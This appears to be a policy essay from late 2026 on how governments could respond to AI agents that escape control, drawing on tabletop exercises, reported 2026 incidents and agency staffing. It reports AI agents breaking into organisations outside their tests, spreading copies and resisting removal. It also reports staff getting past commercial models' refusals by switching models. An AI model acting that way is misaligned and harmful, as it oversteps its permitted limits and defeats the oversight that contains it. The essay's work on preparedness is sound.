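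Players in all four runs wanted to switch off infected machines, but they were much less sure how to do it and doubted that the government could. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. That list covers a large part of the economy, so it is little help in deciding what to unplug first. Players also wanted to know how much harm their emergency measures would do, but nobody could tell them.

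After learning that AI agents were responsible, players in every run wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse. In a study of global measures, Vermeer doubted that using such a pulse was viable. All four groups thought they would need to cooperate with other countries, including China.

Players disagreed most clearly about the public's role. In the two runs that discussed it, some wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Players in two runs also raised security and civil rights concerns about requiring manufacturers to build shutdown switches into many products.

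Smith and colleagues drew up a list of seven capabilities that the players wanted and thought the government lacked or needed to improve:

- A way to shut down particular machines, working with the companies that make and run them, including foreign ones
- Rapid analysis of an AI model, to establish who owns it and whether an attack was deliberate
- Ways to deter other countries from taking advantage of the crisis
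- A means of counterattacking a rogue agent
- Communications that would still work if the agents had compromised ordinary networks
- Backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- A back channel to China, set up in advance

They also wanted playbooks for public messages, diplomacy, targeted shutdowns and continued research on AI for cyberdefence, as well as rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks.

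The government could not build the first two capabilities alone. Players noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and that officials would need information from the owners of affected networks to see what the agents were doing. Smith and colleagues published these findings in October 2025, nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

### A government that had backed the developer

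RAND used a similar method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. It published the results on 1 July 2026. In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers, again for two turns.

The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset, with political and economic consequences. Officials also could not reliably assess the model themselves and depended on the developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might be biased.

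In the first turn, the government could at least put pressure on a company. A developer that controls access to its model can close criminals' accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model, and a government that funds the developer can threaten to end the funding. The government lost this leverage in the second turn, when a competitor's open-weight model appeared with the same capabilities and few safety constraints. Criminals could run their own copies, so closing their FlowGPT accounts would no longer stop them.

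That left the government to protect potential victims, but national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to attacks using AI, so they could not decide whom to help first. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

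Some of the advice would apply to almost any cyber emergency. Officials found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They also thought governments could use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. For example, a contract could require access to incident logs, which would be much easier to negotiate before an attack than during one.

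These exercises bear on loss of control only indirectly. Criminals were directing the attacks, so the event would count as misuse under most definitions, and the officials never had to deal with an agent that nobody had instructed. But a government would face the same problems with the developer in either case. The second turn also resembles one of the hardest loss-of-control cases, an open-weight model running on unidentified computers.

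### A crisis inside a laboratory

Two exercises in 2025 came closer to the events of the following summer because they began with a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held on 8 April alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Symposium participants from government, industry, universities and think tanks played the CIA, the State Department, the Chinese government and others.

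The teams received ambiguous intelligence about the laboratory and had to decide what to do as complications emerged. These included signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had also developed artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, how strongly to respond, how to contain the AI and what the law allowed. The published account describes these questions but not what the teams decided.

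Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one covering every threat. He is probably right that no plan could cover every threat, but a plan doesn't have to do that to be useful. Knowing who could call the laboratory and what to ask would have helped the teams.

The second exercise, in June, used another urgent loss-of-control scenario at a frontier laboratory. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the two exercises to test its expert advisers' suspicion that policymakers knew little about what loss of control was or could involve. It concluded that there was a "very real knowledge and perception gap".

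In August 2026, IST drew a stronger conclusion from the same exercises: that monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what AI could do. This may well be true, but a tabletop exercise is weak evidence for it. An exercise can show that players have never heard of a monitoring system, or would not know how to use its results, but it doesn't test the system itself. The five and a half hours that passed at OpenAI between an alert and the first attempts to stop its agents are much better evidence.

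### Other rehearsals by governments and companies

CISA's June 2024 exercise dealt with attacks on AI systems rather than escapes by them, but it brought together organisations that would have to cooperate in an escape. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that the exercise took place at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. Participants said that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA planned to publish one by the end of 2024, according to Friedman's *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook* (2024).

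In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Participants explored several possible futures instead of managing one emergency, and the exercise led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. According to *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider*, the exercise's conclusion was that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. That conclusion supports writing an emergency plan but gives little guidance on what a duty officer should do in an emergency.

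Two American exercises reported since July 2026 were about conflict with China. In one, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. DiMolfetta (2026) described it in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* on 22 July, the day after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The organisers of the other exercise said Washington needed to prepare for attacks that disrupted civilian services and put pressure on Taiwan without starting a war (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*).

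Practice of this kind would help officials keep water and electricity running whatever had caused an attack, but it would be less useful for dealing with the attacker. Officials can negotiate with a hostile government and may deter it by threatening retaliation, but neither is likely to work on an AI agent that is trying to finish a hacking test. If the agent belonged to an American company, other countries might suspect the United States of launching the attack, and American officials would need practice in proving that it had not.

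AI companies have also been rehearsing, but largely for the political response to a catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after one. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, to influence the laws that would follow. They expected Democrats to move quickly to shut AI down, but to find it difficult because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI and anyone can download an open-weight model.

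OpenAI told Axios that its teams worked through "a range of potential scenarios" and did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

Companies that expect a catastrophe so soon have good reason to plan for the aftermath, and lawmakers will need their technical advice. But rehearsing how to brief Congress would not show how long engineers take to find every running copy of a model, which took OpenAI ten days in July. OpenAI's statement is broad enough to include drills in finding and stopping agents, but does not mention any.

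### Findings that recur

Three problems appear in more than one exercise, and all three also appeared in the real escapes.

| Problem | Robot Insurgency | RAND's European exercises | IST's exercises | The 2026 escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear cause | Players argued about it in every run | Not a main issue, since criminals were responsible | Teams struggled to verify the intelligence | OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the breach that Hugging Face had contained |
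| No agreed trigger | Not a main issue, after 26 deaths | Officials debated whether they faced a national crisis | Teams debated how strongly to respond | On-call staff let OpenAI's test continue in June |
| Dependence on the developer | Players expected to need AI companies' expertise | Officials relied on the developer's own risk assessments | Not among the reported findings | The public relies on OpenAI's account of the June decision |

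The agreement between exercises is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were designed to make the cause unclear to players. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, and IST made its intelligence ambiguous. The exercises could still reveal how badly this uncertainty would disrupt the players' response. In the Robot Insurgency runs, it left them choosing between confronting China and asking for its help.

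The escapes are independent evidence that the cause can be unclear, but they suggest a different remedy. Robot Insurgency players wanted the government to be able to analyse an attack and identify who was responsible. That would be valuable, but in July a government laboratory would have needed OpenAI's logs to identify the source. If developers had already agreed to confirm quickly whether agents were theirs, the answer would probably have come sooner.

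The lack of a trigger also matters below cabinet level. RAND had its players act as the most senior government officials, but a real cabinet would not have known about OpenAI's June alarm, however well it had rehearsed. Exercises should therefore start with an engineer looking at a confusing alert and let the players decide whether to tell the government.

Governments may depend on the developer slightly less than they did in the European scenario, at least in countries with an AI security institute that can test models. But officials would still need the developer's logs to find out what a particular agent had done, as in the dispute over the Medicare portal.

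### How much an exercise can prove

The best argument for tabletop exercises is that they show officials what they don't know without a real crisis. If experienced officials don't know who could disconnect a data centre, the exercise has found a real gap even though the crisis is invented. Smith and colleagues also argue that nobody can predict the effects of advanced AI well enough to write all the necessary policy beforehand. The United States will probably make much of its policy in response to crises, so it helps to know what people will ask for in one.

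It is harder to know how typical the players' reactions were. The four Robot Insurgency groups differed greatly:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
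| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Thirty-three of the 50 players were analysts. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people with government experience, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Such different groups raised many of the same problems, which is somewhat reassuring. But the fourth run deserves much more weight than the third as evidence of how a real Principals Committee would behave.

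Four runs are also very few. Suppose that a proportion *p* of all comparable groups would try to shut down infected machines. The chance that four groups in a row would all do so is *p*⁴:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Even if fewer than half of such groups would attempt a shutdown, the chance of all four doing so would be about one in 20. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs.

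The designers' assumptions also limit the findings. RAND chose to emphasise loss of control, and the second turn of its exercise begins after agents have already spread around the world. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible and that the country needed to prepare beforehand, but the scenario left little room for any other conclusion. If the agents had reached only two companies, players might have been more interested in whom to call and less interested in electromagnetic pulses.

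Players also don't face the consequences of their decisions. They can recommend closing a data centre without hearing from its customers or being sued, so they may act more boldly than they would in office. But they have only two hours to understand an unfamiliar crisis, while real officials would have advisers and perhaps several days. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

None of these exercises had a control group, so they can't show whether a playbook or a new analysis team would improve the response. As a step towards testing this, Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with some of the missing capabilities added and ask players to critique ready-made playbooks. Measuring the effects reliably would take far more runs. If 40% of groups would isolate the right data centre in time without a playbook and 70% would with one, researchers would need about 42 groups of each kind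 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At RAND's minimum of ten players per group, they would need about 840 people.

Practical drills test the response directly, whereas an agency can complete a security assessment without learning whether its defences and response procedures work together. *Train as you fight* (West and Gologorsky, 2026) argues that government agencies need realistic, military-style cyber exercises because checklists and response plans can leave blind spots. Kathy Hsu's FedScoop article *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) calls for agencies and infrastructure operators to share criteria for exercises.

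Hugging Face's experience supports the case for live drills. In a tabletop exercise, a player can say "we analyse the attack logs" and the facilitator will move on. A drill with real logs and commercial AI models would have shown Hugging Face's staff that the models' safety filters would block their requests. A developer and a cloud provider could test containment in a similar way. They could start a harmless agent on a rented machine one weekend, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long the staff took to find and isolate it.

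## Whether these plans have real response capacity behind them

A drill that timed how long staff took to isolate an agent would give governments something they mostly lack, which is evidence that anyone could carry out their plans. Response capacity means having the authority, information, staff and tools to act in time, as distinct from having a written plan. Critics doubt that governments have much of it. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

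1. An effective response needs authority, information, staff and tools, all of them in time.
2. Current plans consist mostly of documents, voluntary practices and reports.
3. Nobody can fill the gap once a fast incident has begun.
4. The plans would therefore fail when needed.

### Who holds each premise

Many planners accept the first premise. Egan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that much of the US AI Action Plan still needed "additional authorities, detailed rulemaking, and dedicated resourcing". Shaffer Shane has a similar worry about Britain, that ministers could order a response and find nothing in place to carry it out.

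The main proponent of the second premise is The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. It points out that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, "but reporting is not response". It argues that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, and that no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

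In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues argue that the US government has too few AI security specialists for a national security crisis, and no way to hire outside experts and give them security clearances quickly enough to help in one.

Speed also came up on 2 December, when two subcommittees held the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026) hearing on AI-enabled cyber incidents. According to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks said attack data was "moving too fast for humans alone". But his conclusion, that defenders should let AI find and stop attacks automatically, was more hopeful than the critics'.

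### Are all four necessary, and are they missing?

When AISI ended its own runs within an hour in July, it had the logs, the off switch, the staff and the authority in one building. OpenAI also had all four on 27 June, but its staff let the test continue. A plan therefore needs both this capacity and a rule about when to use it. A government doesn't need to own all four, because it can rely on a developer's off switch if it can reach the developer and the developer agrees.

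The second premise is strongest for the United States, but even there incident reporting is incomplete. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told the December hearing that the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies still had not taken effect. Until it does, Leiserson said, incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way" instead of going to the government.

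New legislation might add little response capacity. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes the outline of a SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. The act would require AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how much of their research AI is doing, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers, with civil penalties for violations. These duties would be useful, but they would mainly give officials more information, and someone would still have to be available to act on it at any hour.

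Governments have some real powers behind their plans. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a product, the European Commission can restrict a model, and British ministers have very broad emergency powers. But most of these powers are poorly suited to an escaped AI agent, for reasons that differ by country.

### Staff and money

CISA has the most relevant experience in the United States, but it has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since President Trump returned to office. The acting director planned to hire 300 people, but the administration's proposed 2027 budget would eliminate nearly 900 more positions and cut over $700 million if Congress approved it (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

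The departures include David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations about ransomware. CISA would have to do very similar work for the victims of an escaped agent, calling strangers to tell them that an intruder is in their network. Industry leaders and local officials have already told a senator about "reduced responsiveness and support".

Nobody outside CISA can say exactly what it can still do. In September, House Democrats introduced a bill that would make the agency assess whether it has the people and training for its work, including incident response (Starks 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). In November, senators asked the nominee for director, Michael LoSapio, how he would restore the agency, and he gave only high-level answers (Geller 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*).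 The Department of Homeland Security says it has a plan to rebuild CISA within a year, so the decline may not be permanent.

CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The head of NIST has run the centre part-time since.

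The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and its officials now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

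In an emergency, the move could help by putting the people who understand a model in closer contact with those who can call its developer's chief executive. But it could also do harm if it led anyone to soften the technical assessment a president needs when deciding whether to act. Losing three senior people would also hurt a centre this small.

Congress could make the centre more stable. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, even though the centre tests OpenAI's models.

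Britain's AI Security Institute has much more funding, and in October the government announced another £120 million. But the institute describes its work as research, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the new money is for testing, research and technical standards. The same package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

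Both would help potential victims. But none of the security items in the package was for the specialist capability for AI-agent incidents that Narayan had promised Parliament 12 days earlier. The money for that may come from another budget. So far, Britain has paid for people who can explain what an agent might do and for better security on the systems it might attack, but it has not said what it will spend on stopping an agent.

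A basic response desk would not cost a government much. Keeping a duty officer, a cyber analyst and someone who understands AI agents on duty at all times would take about 16 employees, if each worked 1,700 hours a year after leave and training. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the desk's staff would cost about $4 million a year.

- Hours to cover: 3 × 24 × 365 = 26,280 a year
- Staff needed: 26,280 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 16
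- Annual cost: 16 × $250,000 = $4 million

CAISSI could not afford the $4 million desk, which would take 40% of its budget, but that amount is less than 1% of the proposed cut to CISA. With the desk, someone qualified would always answer the phone, though it would not replace the engineers who visit a damaged water plant.

### Could anyone fill the gap during an incident?

Some parts of a response are easier to improvise than others. Hugging Face's staff found a replacement for the commercial AI models that refused their requests, and finished their analysis within hours. Private experts can help before the government has hired them, as long as they don't need classified information. Legal authority can also come fairly quickly when politicians agree. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 within a week of receiving it.

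A response that took a week would have come too late in July, when the agents spent two and a half days inside Hugging Face. It would have been soon enough to help the German wiki, whose moderator deleted spam for six weeks, or the Australian government, which waited 84 days to hear from OpenAI. In the latter two cases, nobody with the power to help knew there was a problem.

The third premise holds for fast incidents and for anything that depends on trust or prior agreement. A developer will not give its logs to a stranger who calls during an incident, and a cloud provider will not disconnect a customer at a stranger's request. Governments have to build those relationships beforehand, but they can leave some of the technical work to whoever is available.

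The plans would probably fail against an AI agent that spread within days and that its developer could not or would not stop, but they might be good enough for one whose developer was reachable and cooperative.

### Can existing agencies and companies cope?

One reply to the critics is that governments already have cyber and disaster agencies, which can adapt. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes roughly this view of cyber defence. It recommends that the executive branch build on the June executive order by acting as a clearinghouse that sets priorities and shares guidelines. The proposal to add AI to Australia's crisis framework, which The Strategist also published, follows the same logic.

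Adapting existing agencies is better than creating a new one, because an escaped agent breaks into computers in familiar ways and a new agency would spend its first year hiring. But this depends on the existing agencies being in good condition, and CISA is not. Adapting them also works less well for an agent that moves money or places orders without hacking anything.

Republicans at the December hearing made a similar argument about the law. Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones, and he doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years, because the technology will have changed by then. Johnson reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, blamed the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents on human choices. Company staff built the test environments, gave the agents passwords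 and oversaw the tests, so the law can hold them responsible if they were careless. Chilson wants the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to use its existing powers.

Chilson is right about the causes, and the threat of an investigation might make a company check its network rules more carefully. But an investigation would do nothing about an agent that is already loose, because the commission's cases take months or years. Burlison's objection to slow rules is a good argument against detailed technical requirements, which would soon be out of date, but a weak one against naming a lead official or setting up a phone line.

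Developers can shut down the models they run themselves but not open-weight models, so the government can't leave every shutdown to them. OpenAI did eventually stop its agents, and no official could have done it faster. Representative Nancy Mace, who chairs one of the two subcommittees, suggested that private organisations might have to lead on cybersecurity safeguards. But open-weight models are getting better. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), companies have been using Chinese open-weight models with abilities like those of Claude Mythos. Companies can run these models on their own systems and modify them.

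Small organisations that fall victim to an incident also can't call on a frontier developer's security team. Leiserson told the hearing that the government "needs to stand in" for the many organisations without the resources to respond. In written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), Leiserson asked Congress to "shore up our institutions", which implies that they are not ready to fill that role.

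Defenders of the present arrangements can also point out that the 2026 cases ended without a national emergency. That is true, and it is the best evidence they have. It shows that companies can handle agents that don't resist being stopped. It is weaker evidence about the future. METR had documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents, none of which became a national emergency. Even if those cases were a fair sample, the usual statistical rule would allow for as many as 7% of such cases turning into one:

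3 ÷ 44 ≈ 7%

These cases are not a fair sample of future ones, because newer models are more capable. It is also unclear whether people contained all of the agents. Many of the Hugging Face runs stopped for unknown reasons, and the public still doesn't know how the German wiki case ended.

Planners reply that a plan has to come first, because a finance ministry will not pay for staff until someone has written down what they will do. This is a fair description of how budgets work, but it only excuses a plan's lack of staff for a while. Wasil and colleagues proposed a preparedness office with a hotline in 2024, and two years later the White House was still designing a reporting system. A plan meant to attract funding should include the number of staff needed and their cost, so that outsiders can check whether the money arrives.

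### False assurance

A plan without capacity could be worse than no plan if people relied on it. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a study of how organisations prepare for disasters they have little hope of controlling. He argued that they work mainly as symbols, persuading the public that experts have a danger under control.

One of Clarke's cases was the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, in which the industry promised to get equipment to a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the response barge was out of service and its equipment was not on board. Help took more than twice as long as promised. The authorities had relied on the plan for years in allowing tankers through the sound.

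The same could happen with AI. A developer might resume a risky test because it had a number to call if something went wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the most prominent advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humanity would get no second try against one. If they are right, no emergency plan would help against a superintelligence, and an official who spent a year writing one would have done better to spend the year working toward an international ban.

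Planners give several reasons to prepare for incidents as well as try to prevent them. Somani and colleagues recommend response protocols alongside preventive measures to reduce the harm from failures. CLTR expects dangerous models to spread anyway, which would leave a country that had relied on prevention alone with no other protection. Egan and colleagues add the political argument that a single accident is less likely to cause a panic that sets the whole industry back if officials have practised their response.

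Much of the work on emergency response also helps with routine testing. A developer that builds a reliable way to stop an agent in an emergency can use it in every ordinary test. Competition for staff is a more serious problem. If CAISI had to staff an emergency desk from its present budget, it would test fewer models and might miss a dangerous one. This is a reason to put the desk at CISA and give it new funding.

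Governments can also guard directly against false assurance. A regulator could forbid developers from counting the government's emergency response as a safeguard when they argue that a model or a test is safe. Officials should also publish drill results, including bad ones. An oil company would have found it hard to keep promising five hours if it had been required to report how long its barge took to load.

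### Is the danger too speculative?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known critics of planning around AI catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and warn that drastic measures against it could worsen other problems. A government that built a large agency for an event that never came would have wasted money and given the agency a motive to exaggerate the threat.

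Narayanan and Kapoor still favour resilience, meaning measures that limit the harm from AI whatever its cause, and those overlap heavily with a good emergency plan. Egan and colleagues partly agree with them. They oppose US policies "built solely on speculative fears", but they also reject waiting for full evidence, because effective safeguards take time to develop.

The escapes have weakened the objection for small incidents, because officials no longer have to speculate about whether agents will break into organisations that nobody told them to attack. RAND argued in 2026 that the risk of AI misbehaving, from minor mistakes to physical damage, would become a normal part of business and national life. Whether an AI could spread worldwide and resist removal is still speculative.

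How much this matters depends on what a government wants to buy. The $4 million desk would pay for itself if, in a given year, it had better than a 1 in 250 chance of preventing $1 billion of damage:

$4 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.4%

Reasonable people could doubt even that figure, but the desk would also be useful against human hackers. Justifying an agency that costs $1 billion a year, or a standing power to shut down parts of the internet, would take far better evidence.

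### Five checks

Five questions would show whether a government has more than a plan. Each has an answer that an outsider could verify.

- **Named lead.** Has the government publicly said which official directs the response when an AI agent is out of control?
- **Power to compel.** Could that official lawfully order a developer or data centre to stop a system that week, without a new law?
- **Round-the-clock contact.** Can a developer, a cloud provider and a victim each reach someone at any hour who understands AI agents?
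- **Rehearsed shutdown time.** Has anyone measured how long it takes to stop every copy of a running agent in a drill with real machines?
- **Funded staff.** Does a budget pay for people whose job is to respond, as opposed to testing or research?

The table applies them to three jurisdictions as of early December 2026.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
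| Named lead | **No.** The Super Intelligence Force handles policy and has announced no role in directing a response | **No.** The NCSC would probably lead if an agent broke into computers | **Partly.** The Commission supervises models, but national agencies protect the computers under attack |
| Power to compel | **Partly.** The government can demand information, but no law clearly lets it stop a private AI system | **Partly.** Very broad powers on British territory, but only if serious damage threatens | **Partly.** Strong powers over models on the market, but probably not over unreleased ones in testing |
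| Round-the-clock contact | **Partly.** CISA takes cyber reports at all hours; the White House's system for AI developers is still in preparation | **Partly.** The NCSC handles cyber incidents at all hours; whether AI specialists are on call is unknown | **Partly.** EU law requires national cyber teams to be available at all times; the AI Office's arrangements are unknown |
| Rehearsed shutdown time | **Unknown** | **Unknown** | **Unknown** |
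| Funded staff | **Partly.** CISA has responders but has lost almost a third of its workforce; CAISSI's $10 million is for testing and standards | **Partly.** The NCSC has cyber responders; the budget for the new AI-agent capability is unknown | **Unknown** for the AI Office; national cyber teams vary |

None of the three has a clear yes on any check. The many entries marked "partly" mostly reflect cyber agencies that would respond well to an AI agent that hacks but less well to one that doesn't. On this evidence, the critics are right that capacity lags behind the plans, but governments would not be starting from nothing.

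Some checks are much easier to pass than others. A president or prime minister could name a lead official immediately, at no cost. A contact desk needs a few million dollars. The power to compel needs legislation with safeguards against abuse, which could take years.

Shutdown time is the most useful of the five because it has to be measured, whereas a government can satisfy the other four with documents alone. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index rated the United States and the United Kingdom the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both then suffered badly from COVID-19. A similar scorecard for AI could mislead in the same way if it mainly counted laws and offices. If an outside observer timed a developer stopping every copy of a test agent in 20 minutes, that would be evidence of response capacity that a written plan can't provide.

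Congress has another chance to ask about this on 10 December, when a House Homeland Security subcommittee is due to hold a hearing on America's readiness for a major incident, titled *Not If, But When*. The four witnesses announced so far come from two security companies, an industry coalition and a research institute. None works for a frontier developer, a cloud provider or the government, so members may have to send the question about shutdown times in writing to someone who isn't testifying.
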